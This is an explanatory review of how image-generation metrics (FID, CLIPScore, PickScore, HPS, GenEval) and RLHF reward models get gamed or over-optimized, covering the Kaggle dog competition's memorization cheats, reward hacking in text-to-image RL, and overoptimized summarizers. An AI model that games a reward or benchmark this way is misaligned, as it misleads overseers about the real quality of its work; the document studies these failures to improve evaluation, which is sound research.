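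The two FFHQ rows suggest a different reason for disagreement. Truncation restricts a generator to its more typical outputs, which makes the images more convincing but less varied. Workers mistook the truncated images for real more often, while FID rose from 4.4 to 13.8. The loss of variety may justify the worse FID, but it is hard to notice when judging images one at a time. So FID and the workers disagree partly because the workers were asked only whether each image was real.

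On five ImageNet categories, the correlation had the right sign but was weak, at −0.282. It also varied with the generator, from −0.300 for SN-GAN to −0.067 for the newer BigGAN. Zhou and colleagues concluded that how well such metrics match human judgement depends on the model and the task.

All of these generators were generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which one network is trained to produce images that a second network classifies as real. Many newer generators are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step. Stein and colleagues argued in 2023 that the usual metrics are unfair to diffusion models. Also in 2023, Kynkäänniemi and colleagues examined how FID depends on ImageNet's categories, and Chen cites their work as evidence that people can manipulate FID.

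### A competition to draw dogs

*On Training Sample Memorization* (Bai, Raffel and Lin, 2021) describes a public competition on the website Kaggle. The 924 teams made more than 11,000 submissions. Each team received 20,579 photographs of dogs and had to submit 10,000 generated ones. Programs could run for up to nine hours on one graphics processor, without internet access so that teams could not bring in extra pictures or models. The top five teams won $2,000 each.

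The organisers expected entrants to cheat by submitting copies of training images, which get an excellent FID. They therefore used a classifier's features to measure the distance from each generated image to the most similar training image, and averaged these distances. If the average fell below a threshold, they divided the FID by that average, so an average of 0.1 made the score about ten times worse. They called the result the Memorization-Informed FID.

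Many teams copied anyway. Some submitted the training images, or cropped and blended versions of them. Others compressed and restored the photographs, losing just enough detail to escape the new penalty. The most elaborate method, the "memorization GAN", looked like an ordinary GAN. Its developers first trained the judging network to recognise only the training images, then froze it and trained the drawing network to produce images it would accept, with a separate input code for each photograph. The method ranked near the top, and the organisers banned it after a long argument about whether it was legitimate. To enforce the rules, they had to read the code of the 1,000 best submissions.

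Copying also seemed to happen unintentionally. Among 500 submissions that passed the review, models with a better FID generated dogs closer to those in the training images, and the correlation between FID and this distance was above 0.95. Some correlation is expected, since a good picture of a dog resembles real pictures of dogs. But Bai and colleagues found a high correlation even among the top 100, whose quality people could barely tell apart, and they take this as a sign of unintentional memorisation.

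The final ranking used a second classifier, NASNet, in place of Inception. The rankings from the two networks had a correlation of 0.93 over all submissions. But among the 500 best legitimate submissions, the average entry moved 95 places when the classifier changed, and only one entry was in the top five on both. A small lead in FID may therefore reflect the choice of Inception as the classifier more than the quality of the images.

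### FID as a training objective

For years, researchers optimised FID only indirectly, by keeping the designs and settings that lowered it. They trained their models on other objectives, and improving those didn't always improve FID. In *When Are Two Scores Better Than One?*, Razafindralambo, Sun and colleagues (2026) found that combining several diffusion models generally improved the value of the training objective but didn't consistently improve FID.

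Every part of the FID formula is differentiable, so in principle a generator can train on it directly. The obstacle was the number of images. A stable estimate takes tens of thousands, but a training step uses about a thousand, and computing gradients through 50,000 images at every step costs too much. Yang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation*, got around this with a running average. After each batch, they update the mean of the generated features:

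$$\mu_g\leftarrow\beta\,\mu_g+(1-\beta)\,\mu_{\text{batch}},\qquad \beta=0.999$$

They update the average products of features in the same way, which gives them the covariance. The distance then reflects many recent images, while the gradient passes only through the current batch. They call the method FD-loss and apply it to generators that have already had ordinary training.

The running average was essential. One small generator started with an FID of 3.31, which worsened to 3.84 when the researchers estimated the distance from single batches of 1,024 images but improved to 0.81 with the running average. The best of the larger generators reached 0.72. The real photographs in ImageNet's validation set score 1.68 against the same training set, so by FID the generated images were closer to the training photographs than other real photographs were. Several earlier generators had also beaten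 1.68, though people could still easily tell their images from real ones.

To find out what FID was missing, Yang and colleagues replaced Inception with other networks. Each network gives its own Fréchet distance, on its own scale, so they divide the distance for generated images by the distance for the validation photographs:

$$\text{FDr}_i=\frac{\text{FD}_i(\text{generated},\ \text{training})}{\text{FD}_i(\text{validation},\ \text{training})}$$

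Real photographs score exactly 1 by this definition. The researchers average the ratio over six networks that differ in design and training data (Inception, ConvNeXt, DINOv2, MAE, SigLIP2 and CLIP) and call the average FDr⁶. They also trained copies of the small generator to reduce the distance as measured by different networks.

| Networks used in the extra training | FID | FDr⁶ |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting generator) | 3.31 | 13.70 |
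| Inception | 0.81 | 10.81 |
| MAE | 6.42 | 6.63 |
| SigLIP2 | 7.71 | 5.85 |
| SigLIP2, Inception and MAE | 0.94 | 4.20 |
| Real validation photographs | 1.68 | 1.00 |

Training on Inception alone, which optimised FID, improved both scores, and the researchers judged the images better than the starting generator's. The copies trained on MAE or SigLIP2 produced objects with better structure, in the researchers' view, but their FID was about twice the starting generator's, so anyone choosing by FID would have rejected them.

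The benefit of training on Inception alone also depended on the generator. For JiT-H, a diffusion model that normally needs many steps per image, FID improved from 1.97 to 0.72, but FDr⁶ worsened from 7.66 to 10.18. The extra training also converted JiT-H to generate images in a single step, which is harder, so training on Inception alone may not be the only cause of the worse FDr⁶.

FDr⁶ has its own weakness as a check, because three of its six networks were used in the training that produced the best results. CLIP was not, so it is a held-out evaluator. For pMF-H, a large generator trained on three networks, FDr⁶ was 1.89, but the individual ratios ranged from 0.35 on MAE, one of the training networks, to 5.77 on CLIP. The average therefore put the images closer to real ones than the CLIP ratio did. Still, the CLIP ratio was 11.68 before the extra training, so much of the improvement carried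 over to a network not used in that training. This is encouraging, though CLIP and SigLIP2 both learned from captioned pictures and may miss some of the same flaws.

### Too much of the same pressure

Yang and colleagues also pushed the Inception-based scores as far as they could by optimising the small generator for them at 100 times the usual learning rate. The Inception Score reached 660, compared with 232 for real photographs, and FID was 2.09, still better than the generator's initial 3.31. But the images had unnatural colours and obvious artefacts, and FDr⁶ rose from 13.70 to 50.66.

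A team that tracked only FID and the Inception Score would have recorded progress on both. In early experiments, the researchers also repeatedly got poor images with an FID between 0.9 and 2.1 and an Inception Score between 500 and 900. These results don't show that training on FID always produces poor images, since the high learning rate may also have done damage and the Inception Score was also a target.

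They then ran a human study, partly to check that FDr⁶ wasn't just a broader metric with the same problem. Seventeen participants cast 2,929 valid votes. For each vote, they saw two grids of nine images from the same ImageNet category, without being told the images' origin, and chose the grid with the higher visual fidelity. In all three families tested, participants preferred the generators with extra training to the same generators without it. Against real photographs, even the best generator lost more often than it won.

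All the generators with extra training in this study used three networks, SigLIP2, Inception and MAE. The votes therefore support training on several kinds of features, but don't establish that people would prefer a generator trained on Inception alone. The evidence for that is the researchers' own inspection and the modest gains in FDr⁶. The question about fidelity also left out variety across the whole set of images, one of the things FID is designed to measure.

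### Noise that beats photographs

Without using a generator, Chen started with 512 small images of random noise and adjusted their pixels by gradient descent until the mean and covariance of their Inception features were close to those of a set of ImageNet photographs. The images still looked like noise to a person, but their FID was 24.7, while a separate set of 512 real photographs scored 58.6. The same procedure on CIFAR-10 gave 31.1 for the noise and 76.0 for the photographs.

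These numbers are far above those of Yang and colleagues because the samples are small. With 512 images and 2,048 features, the estimate of the covariance is poor, so two sets of real photographs look far apart by chance. Chen also scored the noise against the same photographs he had used to adjust it. The noise could therefore match accidental features of that sample, such as a few too many close-ups, which the separate photographs could not do.

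If the noise had matched the first set of photographs perfectly and Chen had scored it against a second set, its FID would have equalled the distance between the two real sets. The noise would then have tied with real photographs instead of beating them. Consistent with this, in another experiment Chen drew artificial features from a fixed two-cluster distribution with the same mean and covariance as the real ones, without adjusting them to a particular sample. With 2,000 features per set, the artificial features scored 24.5 and the real ones 24.3. With 25,000, the scores were 2.00 and 1.99. The noise's win over photographs was therefore due in large part to the test's design, but even a tie would count against FID.

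The experiment is also much more extreme than the optimisation developers use. Chen could change every pixel of every image freely, whereas a generator has to produce all its images from a shared set of parameters. There is no obvious reason why a generator that has already learned to draw dogs would drift towards noise. The stress test by Yang and colleagues is closer to what could go wrong in practice.

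### A test with more than one answer

As an alternative, Chen proposes the Z-resolved Integrated Diagnostic (ZID). It pools the real and generated images and measures how similar each pair is, using the features of a network such as Inception. Let $U_x$ be the total similarity among the $m$ real images and $U_y$ the total among the $n$ generated ones. ZID uses the weighted sum $W = \frac{U_x}{m-1} + \frac{U_y}{n-1}$ and the difference $D = U_x - U_y$.

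If the two sets occupy different regions, images tend to resemble others from their own set, and $W$ is high. If the generated images are too much alike, $U_y$ is large and $D$ is negative. To decide what counts as high or low, the method compares each value with its average when the labels "real" and "generated" are assigned at random, and expresses the difference in standard deviations.

Chen does this with three definitions of similarity, one based on ranks and two on distances at different scales, which gives six numbers. The ZID score combines them so that one strong signal raises the score and the other numbers can't cancel it out. Shuffling the labels many times then gives a p-value for the difference between the two sets. When the evidence is consistent, the method also reports whether the generated images vary too much or too little.

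The ZID score was 17.2 for the noise images and 0.86 for the separate photographs. Chen also altered real features in eight controlled ways, such as shifting them or changing their skewness, and counted how often each method detected the change. ZID detected every kind of change at least 70% of the time. Each of the twelve existing measures he tested, including FID and KID, detected at least one kind 8% of the time or less. But FID was better at some tasks. When Chen removed two of the ten categories in CIFAR-10, FID detected the change 93% of the time and ZID 85%.

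ZID can help developers tune a generator because it shows whether images vary too much or too little. Many image models have a guidance setting that makes images follow the requested category more closely but reduces their variety. Chen tested guidance values of 1, 2, 4 and 8 on a diffusion model called DiT-XL/2. FID was lowest at 2 and rose on both sides, while ZID indicated too much variation at 1 and too little at 4 and 8. ZID also indicated too little variation at 2, where FID was best.

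ZID still depends on the network that supplies the features, so a flaw that doesn't change those features will not affect the score. Chen's evidence comes from altered features and from generators at different settings, and he does not compare ZID with human ratings. He also optimised the noise images against FID, and training a generator to lower its ZID score might expose different weaknesses.

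## Text-to-image models: scores trained on human choices

FID can't rate an individual picture and doesn't use prompts, so swapping the prompts among a text-to-image model's pictures would not change the score.

*Pick-a-Pic* (Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues, 2023) asked people to compare pictures that nine models had drawn for 100 photo captions. It also calculated which model would win each comparison by FID. The two sets of win rates had a correlation of −0.90, so FID ranked the models in nearly the reverse of people's order. One likely reason is that high guidance settings worsen FID but usually produce pictures that people prefer.

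### CLIPScore

A common way to score the match between a picture and a text came from research on image captions. Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues (2021), in *CLIPScore*, wanted to grade captions without reference captions written by people. They used CLIP, a pair of neural networks that its developers trained on 400 million pictures and captions from the web. One network turns a picture into a vector $v$ and the other turns a text into a vector $c$. Training makes the vectors of matching pairs similar and those of mismatched pairs different. The score is based on the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

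$$\text{CLIPScore}(c,v)=2.5\cdot\max(\cos(c,v),\,0)$$

In practice the cosine rarely exceeds 0.4, so the factor of 2.5 stretches the scores over a range from about 0 to 1.

CLIPScore reached a Kendall's tau of 0.51 on one set of expert ratings of captions, compared with 0.50 for the best earlier metric, which needed reference captions. CLIPScore was higher for a true caption than for a copy with one wrong noun 87% of the time. But when both captions were correct and written by people, the score was higher for the one that raters preferred only 56.5% of the time.

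Image researchers use CLIPScore to compare several pictures for one prompt, rather than several captions for one picture. Often all the pictures fit the prompt, so people choose by appearance, which CLIP was not trained to judge.

### Learning from people's choices

To build ImageReward, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *ImageReward*, had trained annotators rank four to nine pictures for each of 8,878 prompts written by real users. The rankings gave 136,892 pairs of a preferred picture $x_w$ and a rejected one $x_l$. A network computes a score $f$ from the prompt $c$ and a picture, and training minimises:

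$$-\log\sigma\big(f(c,x_w)-f(c,x_l)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

This is the Bradley–Terry model again, with a network supplying the strengths.

Kirstain and colleagues instead collected choices from people who wanted the pictures for themselves. Users of their web app typed a prompt, saw two pictures and either picked one or declared a tie. The app replaced the rejected picture with a new one. The researchers fine-tuned CLIP on 583,747 of these examples, from 4,375 users, and called the result PickScore. Its training objective is the same, except that a tie counts as half a win for each picture.

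The Human Preference Score (HPS) has gone through three versions, and the collection of choices behind it has grown from 25,000 to 798,000 to 1.17 million. For the third, Ma, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *HPSv3*, added pictures from newer generators and high-quality photographs, and had 9 to 19 people judge each new pair. They also replaced CLIP with Qwen2-VL, a vision-language model with 7 billion parameters. HPSv3 outputs a mean $\mu$ and a spread $\sigma$ for each picture instead of a single score $r$. The predicted chance that the first picture wins is an average over the possible scores:

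$$P(x_1\succ x_2)=\iint \frac{\mathcal N(r_1\mid\mu_1,\sigma_1)\,\mathcal N(r_2\mid\mu_2,\sigma_2)}{1+e^{-(r_1-r_2)}}\,dr_1\,dr_2$$

The spread lets the network represent uncertainty about pairs on which people disagree. Using the spread raised accuracy on the newest test set by only 0.6 points, while replacing CLIP with the larger model raised it by 13.4.

Ma and colleagues tested the scores on held-out human choices from four collections. The table shows the percentage of these choices that each score predicted correctly. HPD is the Human Preference Dataset used to train HPS.

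| Score | ImageReward data | Pick-a-Pic | HPDv2 | HPDv3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 57.1 | 60.8 | 65.1 | 48.6 |
| ImageReward | 65.1 | 61.1 | 74.0 | 58.6 |
| PickScore | 61.6 | 70.5 | 79.8 | 65.6 |
| HPSv2 | 65.7 | 63.8 | 83.3 | 65.3 |
| HPSv3 | 66.8 | 72.8 | 85.4 | 76.9 |
| Human agreement | 65.3 | 68.0 | 59.9 | 76.5 |

The figures in the last row aren't directly comparable, because the collections measure agreement differently. The ImageReward figure is how often two annotators agreed, while the Pick-a-Pic figure is how often friends and colleagues of the researchers correctly guessed a user's choice. Kirstain and colleagues call PickScore's 70.5% "superhuman", but add that the human guessers didn't know what the user had in mind. Random guessing would have scored 56.8% on that test, because ties earn half a point. On HPDv2, the scores match human choices far more often than raters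 agree with each other, probably because several people judged each pair and their combined verdict is easier to predict than one person's.

All the older scores did worse on HPDv3 than on HPDv2, and CLIP did no better than chance. Nobody had optimised the HPDv3 images against these scores, but many came from newer generators.

The scores help when they are used only to choose among generated pictures. Kirstain and colleagues generated several pictures per prompt, varying the random noise and adding phrases such as "award-winning" to the prompt, and kept the one with the highest PickScore. Raters preferred it to the model's ordinary output 71.4% of the time. However, the researchers noticed that PickScore sometimes favoured an attractive picture over one more faithful to the prompt.

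### Training a generator on a score

Write $x_T$ for the noise that a diffusion model starts from, $x_0$ for the finished picture and $x_t$ for the stages in between. *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (2023) introduced a method called DDPO, which treats each denoising step as a decision and rewards the whole sequence with the score $r$ of the finished picture. *Understanding Sampler Stochasticity in Training Diffusion Models for RLHF* (2025) writes the gradient as:

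$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb E\Big[\,r(x_0,c)\sum_t\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c)\Big]$$

Here $p_\theta$ is the probability that a generator with parameters $\theta$ takes a given step. Training makes steps that lead to high-scoring pictures more likely. Later methods draw several pictures for the same prompt and reinforce those that score above the group's average. One of them, Flow-GRPO, works on flow-matching models, which are closely related to diffusion models. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Kao and colleagues, 2026) reports that Flow-GRPO combined PickScore with GenEval, an automatic check of whether a picture contains the right objects.

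Reinforcement learning needs only the value of the score. But a score such as PickScore is a neural network, so developers can also calculate how a small change to each pixel would affect the score. They can pass this gradient back through the denoising steps to the generator's parameters. DRaFT works this way, as does ReFL, which Xu and colleagues built for ImageReward. They found that ImageReward's scores separated good pictures from bad ones after about 30 of 40 steps. ReFL therefore stops at a random step among the last ten, predicts the finished picture from there and passes the gradient through that step alone.

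Gradients specify exactly how to adjust the generator to raise the score, including through changes that no viewer would consider an improvement. Hong and colleagues report that the developers of a rival reinforcement-learning method suspected this made gradient methods more prone to reward hacking.

### What over-optimisation looked like

Hong and colleagues trained Janus-Pro, an image generator with about a billion parameters, on different rewards and tracked eight scores during training. With HPS as the reward, the HPS and aesthetic scores rose, while the scores for correct objects and faithfulness to the prompt fell. The pictures developed vivid backgrounds and over-saturated colours, and the scores began to collapse shortly after 1,200 steps.

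When the reward came instead from Grounding DINO, an object detector, the generator got better at including the requested objects, but its HPS and aesthetic scores fell, and it drew simpler, less varied scenes with the object in the middle. Combining the two rewards made training more stable but did not fix the over-saturation. PickScore, which was not used as a reward in any of these runs, did not rise consistently.

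Training on any of the rewards also produced pictures with structural faults, such as duplicated limbs, distorted tennis rackets and a human body merged with a bear's head. To find out why, the researchers put together 202 pairs of pictures, one with such a fault and one without. HPS was higher for the picture without the fault in 108 pairs and for the faulty one in 94, barely better than chance, so training a generator on HPS does little to discourage these faults. Grounding DINO gave both pictures the same score in 143 pairs. ImageReward was the most accurate of the existing scores, at 68%.

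Other researchers have seen similar problems. According to Hong and colleagues, DRaFT's developers found that their models sometimes lost variety and produced visual patterns specific to the reward. Ma and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 1.4, an older generator, with four scores. All four made the pictures more attractive, but training on HPSv2 also made the generator add pointless accessories, decorative lights and objects that the prompt hadn't mentioned. They saw much less of this with HPSv3, but HPSv3 is their own score and they judged the pictures themselves.

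Selecting pictures by score can also make them worse. In another experiment, Ma and colleagues picked the highest-scoring picture in each of several rounds and used it as the starting point for the next. When they scored with PickScore, the colours became over-saturated and the pictures strayed from the prompt.

### Remedies

The usual safeguard against reward hacking is a KL penalty, which Flow-GRPO uses to keep the generator close to its starting point. But He, Ye and colleagues (2025) point out in *GARDO* that the starting model is usually mediocre, so the penalty slows learning and discourages new kinds of pictures that might be better. Their method applies the penalty selectively, adjusts it during training and encourages variety. They report less reward hacking and more variety on held-out metrics, without slowing learning. Developers can also stop training early, but *Pareto-Guided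 Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026) argues that this does not remove the cause of the hacking.

Some researchers change the reward. *Confidence-aware Reward Optimization for Fine-tuning Text-to-Image Models* (2024) introduced TextNorm, which compares a picture's score for the requested prompt with its scores for similar prompts that ask for something else. A glossy picture that would score well for any of these prompts gets a low reward. TextNorm combines ImageReward and PickScore, and one version includes a penalty for uncertainty. This should discourage pictures that ignore the prompt, but a picture of a dog with five legs can still get a high reward because it matches "a dog" better than "a cat". For methods that use the reward model's gradient, *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models* (2026) takes the gradient from a smoothed version of the model, so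 that tiny changes to a picture can't raise the score sharply.

Hong and colleagues added a reward aimed at the structural faults. Their ArtifactReward is the probability that a vision-language model answers "no" when asked whether a picture contains unrealistic artefacts. They refined the wording of the question automatically, using only about 200 example pictures. ArtifactReward was right on 80% of the 202 pairs.

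They then measured the effect on a benchmark called WISE:

| Reward used in training | Consistency with prompt | Realism | Aesthetic quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original Janus-Pro) | 0.242 | 0.355 | 0.379 |
| HPS | 0.296 | 0.452 | 0.612 |
| HPS and ArtifactReward | 0.300 | 0.576 | 0.547 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.291 | 0.410 | 0.440 |
| Grounding DINO and ArtifactReward | 0.315 | 0.555 | 0.507 |

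ArtifactReward improved realism in both cases, though with HPS it reduced aesthetic quality somewhat. The results also complicate the account of over-optimisation, because even the generator trained on HPS alone scored higher than the original on all three measures. However, WISE uses GPT-4o as its judge, which may overlook some of the same faults. ArtifactReward also gave the faulty picture the higher score in 39 of the 202 pairs, and a generator trained for longer might exploit those errors.

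*PAST* (2026) rewards intermediate steps as well as the finished picture, but still describes reward hacking in diffusion models as unresolved. The problem extends to video. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) lists SoliReward, a method for making video reward models harder to hack.

### When the models change and the checker does not

An automatic checker can also stop agreeing with people even when nobody trains a model to score well on it. GenEval, released in 2023, has 553 short prompts that ask for particular objects, numbers, colours and positions. An object detector finds the objects in each picture, and CLIP identifies their colours. At its release, GenEval matched human judgement on 83% of pictures.

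*GenEval 2* (Kamath, Chang and colleagues, 2025) collected 23,226 new human judgements of pictures from eight generators. The table lists six of the generators, with the percentage of pictures that GenEval and people marked as correct.

| Generator | GenEval | People |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 44.8 | 42.5 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 53.5 | 56.6 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 69.6 | 77.0 |
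| Bagel | 78.8 | 87.7 |
| Qwen-Image | 81.4 | 92.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 75.4 | 93.1 |

GenEval's scores were within about three points of human scores for the two oldest generators but 17.7 points too low for Gemini. Papers often claim progress from gains of two or three points. GenEval also ranked Gemini below Bagel, although people scored Gemini more than five points higher.

Kamath and colleagues call this benchmark drift. The detector was trained on COCO, a collection of photographs in which dining tables usually appear from above, surrounded by chairs or people. When a newer generator draws a table differently, the detector may label it a bench. Over-optimisation usually makes a score too high, whereas drift made GenEval's scores too low. The two can combine when a developer uses GenEval as a reward, as in Flow-GRPO, because the generator is then rewarded for drawing tables the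 way COCO shows them.

The low scores also hid that the test had become too easy. When a language model first expanded the prompts with more detail, people marked 96.7% of Gemini's pictures as correct, while GenEval reported 82.1%. In *EPIC* (2026), GPT-5.5 also re-examined 227 pictures that GenEval had rejected and accepted 190 of them. That audit used a model instead of people and could not find pictures that GenEval had wrongly accepted.

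GenEval 2 has 800 harder prompts, such as "seven purple flamingos playing with a green sheep behind five metal croissants". Each prompt contains 3 to 10 elements (objects, attributes, numbers and relations). According to human annotators, the best generator got every element right for only 35.8% of prompts.

The new scoring method, Soft-TIFA, asks a vision-language model one question about each element and records the probability $p_i$ that it assigns to the correct answer. For a prompt with $N$ elements, the score is the geometric mean:

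$$\Big(\prod_{i=1}^{N}p_i\Big)^{1/N}$$

With probabilities of 0.95, 0.95 and 0.2, the ordinary average is 0.70 but the geometric mean is 0.57, so one missing element lowers the geometric mean more. Given one correct and one incorrect picture, Soft-TIFA scores the correct one higher 94.5% of the time, compared with 92.4% for VQAScore, which uses a single question about the whole prompt.

Soft-TIFA is better at ranking pictures than at estimating how many are correct. Gemini scored 44.6 on it, but people judged only 31.0% of Gemini's pictures fully correct. This overestimate is nearly as large as GenEval's underestimate.

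Kamath and colleagues also tested whether Soft-TIFA would drift, using three vision-language models released between August 2024 and September 2025 as judges. VQAScore agreed less with people on generators released after the judge. Soft-TIFA's agreement fell less, perhaps because a question about one object is easier to answer when the picture's style is unfamiliar. The researchers warn that Soft-TIFA could still drift over a longer period and recommend regular audits against human judgement.

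Regularly replacing the prompts solves only part of the problem. *DynT2I-Eval* (2026) continually generates new ones, which makes it harder to tune a generator to a fixed set, but the paper acknowledges that errors in the automatic judge remain. *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* (2026), which presents a training method for image generators, reports GenEval 2 scores from both the official judge and a second vision-language model. The second model also answers four yes-or-no questions about each picture to detect visual styles not requested in the prompt.

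## Chat assistants: reward models trained on human comparisons

Developers of chat assistants use human choices much as the makers of ImageReward and PickScore do. They ask people which of two replies is better, train a reward model on the answers, and then train the assistant to raise the reward model's score. Researchers introduced this method, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in 2017 for games and robotics. An assistant gets requests of every kind, so its reward model has to score code, medical advice and poems on a single scale.

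### The three steps

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) applied RLHF to summaries of Reddit posts. They started from a language model trained to imitate the summaries that posters wrote of their own posts.

First, hired labelers read a post and two summaries of it and picked the better summary. In an earlier project, labelers had rewarded summaries that the researchers thought were poor, so this time the researchers trained the labelers and monitored their choices. The labelers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, and the researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. The published dataset has 64,832 comparisons.

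Second, they fitted the reward model, which takes a post $x$ and a summary $y$ and outputs a number $r_\theta(x,y)$. Training adjusts the parameters $\theta$ to minimise the same Bradley–Terry loss as for ImageReward, averaged over all comparisons. For one comparison, the loss is 0.31 if the preferred summary scores one point higher than the other and 1.31 if it scores one point lower.

Third, they trained the summariser $\pi$ with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement-learning method that changes a model in small steps. The reward for a summary was its score minus a penalty:

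$$R(x,y)=r_\theta(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}$$

Here $\pi_0$ is the model before this training, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. If training makes a summary 20 times more likely and $\beta$ is 0.05, the penalty is 0.15. The average of the logarithm over the model's outputs is the KL divergence from the starting model. The penalty keeps the outputs varied and similar to those the reward model was trained on.

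People preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with this method to those Reddit users had written of their own posts 61% of the time. For a model ten times larger that had only learned by imitation, the figure was 43%. Some of the gain came from length, because models trained with the method wrote longer summaries. After the researchers corrected for length, people still preferred the summaries of their 6.7-billion-parameter model about 65% of the time.

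### Summaries that people liked less

Stiennon and colleagues trained several summarisers, each with a different penalty, against an early version of their reward model to test the effects of stronger optimisation. People liked the summaries more after light optimisation. As optimisation increased further, the reward model predicted more gains but people liked the summaries less, and eventually its scores were negatively correlated with people's preferences.

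The most heavily optimised model wrote strange summaries. One, of a post by a 28-year-old man who wanted to learn gymnastics, began "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons". Summaries of unrelated posts shared stock phrases such as "negatively effecting" and "pls halp". The summaries resemble the universal translations that scored highly on BLEURT, though each still gave the rough gist of its post.

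Tests of the later reward models on fixed examples revealed some of the flaws that training could exploit. When a person had improved a summary by shortening it, the larger reward model scored the shorter version higher only 63% of the time, while other people preferred it 76% of the time. The smaller reward model often favored summaries that asked for advice, even when the request was out of place. When the researchers added "What should I do?" to the end of summaries from a forum for embarrassing stories, where nobody asks for advice, the score rose in about two-thirds of cases.

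Stiennon and colleagues also measured how often labelers agreed with various scorers, including ROUGE, a word-overlap metric for summaries that is similar to BLEU. They measured this once on pairs of summaries from the imitation model and once on pairs from the model trained with human feedback.

| Labelers' agreement with | Imitation model | Model trained with human feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Another labeler | 70.8% | 60.4% |
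| Larger reward model | 69.7% | 62.3% |
| Smaller reward model | 67.5% | 57.4% |
| ROUGE | 56.9% | 49.9% |

All four figures fall by 7 to 10 points. Labelers agreed less even with each other, probably because good summaries are harder to tell apart, so optimisation may not be the cause of the reward models' fall. The larger reward model still matched a labeler about as often as a second labeler did, although the figure for labelers has a standard error of 6 points. ROUGE fell to chance, and it also did worse as a target. When the researchers used best-of-$n$ with up to 2,048 summaries, quality peaked sooner and much lower with ROUGE than with any of the reward models.

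### A reward model in place of people

Tracing the whole rise and fall in quality is expensive because it takes human ratings at many levels of optimisation and for many reward models. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided this cost by replacing the human raters with the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. They called it the gold reward model and treated its scores as the truth.

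A language model with 1.2 billion parameters wrote pairs of replies to a broad range of instructions, and the gold model labelled the higher-scoring reply in each pair as preferred. The researchers set aside a tenth of the resulting 100,000 comparisons for testing and trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on the rest. They optimised replies against each proxy, by best-of-$n$ or by PPO, and recorded the proxy and gold scores. They shifted the scores so that the starting model averaged 0, and scaled the gold score so that one unit is one standard deviation.

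In every case the gold score rose and later fell, while the proxy score went on rising. With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, two formulas fitted the gold score $R$:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d\,(a-b\,d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(a-b\log d)$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ differ for each method and proxy. Roughly, $a$ describes how fast quality improves at first, and $b$ describes how strongly the proxy's errors reduce it. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula using data up to $n=1{,}000$, then tested it with up to 60,000 replies per request, where it still predicted the gold score well. The formula for reinforcement learning can't be right very close to the start, because its slope is infinite at $d=0$.

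The gold score peaks where its derivative is zero. For best-of-$n$, $a-2bd=0$ gives a peak of $a^2/4b$ at $d=a/2b$, and the score returns to zero at twice that distance, $d=a/b$. For reinforcement learning, $a-b\log d-b=0$ gives a peak of $b\,e^{a/b-1}$ at $d=e^{a/b-1}$, and the score returns to zero at $e$ times that distance.

The values below are invented, with $a=1$ and $b=0.25$ for best-of-$n$ and $a=0.6$ and $b=0.2$ for reinforcement learning. The third column gives the number of replies best-of-$n$ needs to reach each KL divergence.

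| $d$ | KL divergence | $n$ | Gold score, best-of-$n$ | Gold score, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 6 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 4 | 147 | **1.00** | 0.92 |
| 4 | 16 | 24 million | 0.00 | 1.29 |
| 7.4 | 55 | out of reach | – | **1.48** |
| 12 | 144 | out of reach | – | 1.24 |
| 20.1 | 403 | out of reach | – | 0.00 |

Under these values, a developer who draws 147 replies per request and keeps the top-scoring one gets replies one standard deviation better than the starting model's. Drawing more than 147 makes the result worse. With 24 million, the chosen reply would be no better on average than one picked at random, and beyond that it would be worse. Drawing that many replies is impractical, so a developer using best-of-$n$ would stop well before this point. Training has no such limit, and a developer who watches only the proxy score would see steady progress through every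 row of the last column.

The table also reflects a real difference between the methods. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-$n$, both to improve replies and to spoil them. Best-of-$n$ only picks among the starting model's own replies, so its divergence grows roughly with $\log n$, whereas each step of reinforcement learning changes a model that earlier steps have already changed. A KL divergence of 16 can therefore be ruinous for best-of-$n$ and harmless for reinforcement learning, and Gao and colleagues advise against using KL divergence to compare the two. The methods looked more alike when they plotted the gold score against the proxy score, though reinforcement learning reached a higher peak.

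### Why the gold score falls

Random error in the proxy alone would not produce these curves. Suppose the proxy score were the gold score plus independent noise, both with bell-shaped distributions. Picking replies with high proxy scores would partly favour those whose noise happened to be high, so the gold score would rise more slowly than the proxy score, but it would never fall. If the gold score and the noise had equal variance, a reply with a proxy score 2 above average would have an expected gold score 1 above average.

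Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the fall mainly to replies unlike any that the proxy learned from. If longer replies were always better in the training data, the proxy may learn to score longer replies higher. Optimisation then produces replies longer than any in that data, where extra length no longer improves them. Gao and colleagues identify this kind of failure mostly with $b$, and the slower rise caused by noise with $a$.

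### Bigger reward models, more data and the KL penalty

Larger proxies gave higher gold scores and could be optimised further before the gold score fell. For reinforcement learning, $b$ fell smoothly as the proxy grew, while $a$ hardly changed. A small change in $b$ has a large effect on the peak because $b$ appears in an exponent in the peak's formula. In the invented example, lowering $b$ from 0.20 to 0.18 raises the peak from 1.48 to 1.86 and moves it from a KL divergence of 55 to 106.

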